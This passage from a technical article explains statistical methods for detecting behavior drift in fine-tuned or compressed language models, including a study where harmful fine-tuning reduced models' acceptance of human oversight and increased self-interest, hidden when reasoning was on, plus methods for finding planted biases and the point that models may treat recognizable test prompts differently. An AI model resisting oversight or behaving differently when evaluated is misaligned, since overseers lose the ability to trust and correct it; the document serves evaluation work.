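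An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The evaluator declares a tolerance of $m$ points and runs two one-sided tests, a procedure that Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. One test assumes that the modified model's score is at least $m$ points lower than the baseline's, and the other that it is at least $m$ points higher. If the data reject both assumptions at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the difference is within the tolerance. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. (The upper bounds in Section 8 needed only one test because a disagreement rate cannot be negative.)

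The two kinds of test can give any combination of results. In this table the tolerance is 2 points:

| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Difference detected | Equivalent within ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −3.4 to 4.4 | −2.8 to 3.8 | no | no |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.3 | −0.2 to 1.2 | no | yes |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | yes | yes |
| 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 to 5.1 | 2.2 to 4.8 | yes | no |

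The first two rows have the same estimated difference, which is not statistically significant in either, but only the second row is evidence that the models are close. The third row shows a real change that is small enough to accept.

In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) suggest choosing the tolerance by asking how large an effect would change a decision. For generic drugs, regulators normally require the 90% interval for the ratio between the two drugs to lie within 0.80 to 1.25. Developers who compress language models rarely set a tolerance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had declared a numerical tolerance in advance.

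Singh also calculates how many questions such a claim would need. When both models answer the same questions, the answer depends on the share $p_d$ of questions that exactly one of them gets right:

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

On MMLU, $p_d$ was typically 14%. For a tolerance of 2 points, Singh gives 2,164 as the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. The chance is actually 60%, because the estimate can stray too far in either direction. An 80% chance requires about 3,000 questions, which is the result of replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the calculation. If the true difference is 1 point, an 80% chance requires about 8,700.

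Most published evaluations neither show drift nor rule it out. Singh drew on public records to collect 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Among newer models compressed by one vendor, 78% of the comparisons showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence within 2 points. A model can also change while its score stays the same. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they answered different questions correctly.

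### A harmful shift that disappears when the model reasons

Even a precise null result applies only to the configuration the evaluator tested. The clearest example is Kaplan's October 2026 study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on 6,000 medical questions with answers: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. Kaplan varied the dose, meaning the share of answers that were subtly harmful, from 0% to 100%.

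The main tests covered self-interest (whether the model declines resources or access its task does not need) and acceptance of human oversight. Each had 30 questions, each phrased six ways, for a total of 180 prompts. A third test used 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. Every model answered every prompt twice, and another language model judged whether each answer was aligned. Drift is the difference in the share of aligned answers between a model and a copy fine-tuned only on correct advice.

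Kaplan resampled whole questions, so the 360 answers per model on self-interest count as 30 independent units.

Kaplan reports the minimum detectable drift for each comparison, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. The minimum was about 3 points for self-interest with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, where the answers varied more. Halving the minimum takes four times as many questions. Many published studies report changes too small for their samples to detect reliably. For example, distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

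The self-interest results for Qwen, in percentage points, were:

| Harmful share of training answers | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At the 75% dose with reasoning on, the 95% interval for drift was −3.2 to +1.4 points. Kaplan also gives an equivalence bound of ±2.9 points, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. An evaluator with a tolerance of 5 points would have passed this model. With the same weights and reasoning off, drift was −30.4 points (−39.7 to −21.2), and the model gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned first.

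With reasoning on, more questions would only have narrowed the interval around an estimate close to zero. The evaluator had to turn reasoning off to find the shift, and operators do turn it off to save time and money.

The ±2.9 bound has weaknesses of its own. Kaplan used ±5 points as a reference but did not fix it before taking the measurements. The bound also leaves out variation between server instances. The two models ran on different instances, and the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between instances.

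Discarding unfinished answers probably hid some drift too. When Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, and a drift of 4.4 points appeared at the 75% dose. The longest reasoning may therefore come before the worst answers, though the evidence is tentative.

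Just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift at the 75% dose from 20.9 points to 4.7, but it is unclear why. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence seemed to remove some of the drift, but less than reasoning did. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may bring back the effects of the original safety training.

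To check whether an old safety evaluation still applies, a drift check should compare the modified model with the model that the developer originally evaluated. Kaplan's main comparison is with a copy trained on correct advice, which isolates the effect of the harmful answers but leaves out the effect of fine-tuning itself. With reasoning off, that copy's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the unmodified Qwen's.

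### What an overall score missed

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of Qwen with 47 questions on seven dimensions of behavior. After fully harmful training, the overall share of aligned answers changed by −2.6 points, with an interval of −8.2 to +2.4. But the self-interest dimension worsened by about 18 points and the oversight dimension by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

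The overall score was unlikely to show this. If two of seven equally weighted dimensions fall by 17 points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by about 5 points, which is less than the minimum detectable drift of about 7.6 points implied by the width of the interval. An evaluator who cares about particular behaviors should set a tolerance for each one and make each sample large enough to test it.

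Kaplan then tested those two dimensions with new questions, on which self-interest worsened by 12 points instead of 18.

The study is strong evidence that a harmful change can disappear in one configuration, but weak evidence about how often this happens. It tested only two small open models, mostly with one training run per dose, and Kaplan induced the drift on purpose. All the self-interest and oversight questions were written for the study, so the results do not estimate how often users would encounter the changed behavior.

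### Rare changes

A modification may change behavior on only a few prompts. If it affects one prompt in a million, an evaluator needs about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the change at least once, by the rule of three (Section 8). Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 sightings, or 100 million prompts.

A behavior can also be rare because the model seldom produces it even on prompts that invite it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

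### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare answers common and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and weights each answer by how much less likely it is under the model being tested. If $q(y)$ is the tested model's probability for answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the altered model's, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

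$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{q(y_i)}{r(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the altered model once in 10. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. If each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the tested model, the estimated rate for the tested model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the tested model directly would take about 550,000 answers to reach the same precision. In practice, this likelihood ratio varies from answer to answer, so the gain is usually much smaller.

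Angell and colleagues altered their models by adding a vector to the internal activations that pushes the model toward harmful answers. They mixed in some of the original model's probabilities so that every answer the original could give remained possible. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and across all their tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it is weakest for the rarest behavior.

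The method requires the model's weights, and each estimate applies to one prompt. Rewording a prompt can greatly change the estimate. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but for one paraphrase of the question it was 19%.

Evaluators can also use importance sampling to search for rare prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated how often random prompts would make a model choose a particular next token, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 model calls and checked the results against about 4.3 billion random prompts. Importance sampling did better than ordinary sampling, which almost always produced an estimate of zero. However, the models had at most four layers, the behavior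 was a single token, and the prompts were artificial strings of independently drawn tokens.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small sample. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing the behavior, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and use it to predict the worst case among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution.

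### Amplifying the difference between two models

When nobody knows which behavior has changed, an evaluator can exaggerate the whole change and read what comes out. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this by generating text from the logits

$$z_{\text{amplified}}=z_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose an answer can begin with only one of two tokens, and one of them is harmful. If the harmful token's logit is 12 below the other's in the baseline and 9 below it in the modified model, its probability rises from about 6 in a million to 1 in 8,000. With $\alpha=2$, the gap shrinks to 3, and the harmful token appears about 5% of the time.

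In one experiment, Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about 1 in 10,000 times, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification.

Goodfire warns that the method finds behaviors but does not measure how common they are, so the 1 in 30 does not estimate anything users will see. If $\alpha$ is too high, the text becomes incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text instead of generating text, and lists the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most often. For models with deliberately planted biases, the list pointed to more than a third of the biases. These results are also leads, and the evaluator still has to test whether the suspected behavior occurs and how often.

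Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use amplification to estimate the rate of a failure that the evaluator has already specified. They study fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model back through the original and beyond. They use an unlabeled scan to find an amplification strength at which the failure should be common but not close to its maximum. At that strength they generate about 1,000 answers, count the failures, and use the token probabilities to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength. They then extend that trend back to the real models.

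In one test, Qwen3-8B had to complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At a strength of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 completions were insecure, or 12.1%. The original model is at strength 0 and the fine-tuned one at −1. Suppose the logarithm of the failure rate falls by 1.6 for each unit of strength. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away, so its estimated rate is

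$$0.121\times e^{-5.5\times1.6}\approx 0.000018$$

or about 1 in 55,000. If the true slope were 1.4, the rate would be three times as high. Of the 41 published estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. That is accurate enough to separate a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, but it does not provide an upper bound.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it requires | Result |
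|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Outputs on prompts from the population | Estimate with a bound |
| Importance sampling over answers (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | Estimate for each tested prompt |
| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton) | Model weights and an exact description of the prompt distribution | Estimate for that distribution |
| Forecasting from the riskiest prompts (Jones and colleagues) | Each prompt's probability of the behavior | Forecast, if later prompts are similar |
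| Amplification with extrapolation (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Both models' full next-token distributions | Estimate, if the trend holds |
| Amplification alone (Goodfire) | Both models' logits | Lead |
| Listing boosted tokens (Kocher and colleagues) | Both models' logits | Lead |

A model may also answer fixed, recognizable test prompts differently from ordinary ones. Testing on an unpredictable random sample of real requests reduces this risk because nothing marks those requests as a test.

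### A sound reporting statement

"We found no significant difference between the models" leaves out almost everything a reader needs. A better statement for an invented customer-support assistant might read:

> The test team compared the 4-bit assistant with the original 16-bit model. After the supplier had finalized the 4-bit model, the team drew a simple random sample of 1,500 requests from the 412,000 English text requests that the service received in October 2026 from customers who allow storage. Both models ran on the same servers under the same load, with the October system prompt, greedy decoding and reasoning off. The team compared the models' most probable tokens at one random position in each of the original's answers. They differed in 20 of 1,500 cases (1.33%), including 6 requests on which the 4-bit model failed to run. The 95% upper bound is 1.93%, below the 2% tolerance that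 the team set before drawing the sample. The original differed from itself in 2 cases. The 4-bit model refused 12 requests that the original answered, counting the 6 failures as refusals, and answered 9 that the original refused. Its refusal rate was 0.2 percentage points higher (90% interval −0.3 to +0.7), within the preset tolerance of 1 point in either direction. These results do not cover reasoning mode, other languages, images, customers who opted out of storage, or requests after October. A behavior that appeared in none of the 4-bit model's answers could still affect up to 0.2% of requests in the population.

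Because the team compared one position per answer, long and short answers count equally. The sample was also large enough for the refusal test. The models made different refusal decisions on 1.4% of requests, and at that rate about 1,200 requests give an 80% chance of confirming that the refusal rates differ by less than 1 percentage point, if the true difference is zero. The last sentence of the statement helps readers judge scale, since 0.2% of 412,000 requests is about 820.

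Singh also recommends releasing the result for every item, so that others can repeat the test with a different tolerance. Customers' requests are usually private, but the team could leave out the text and publish one row per request, showing the two refusal decisions and whether the tokens matched.
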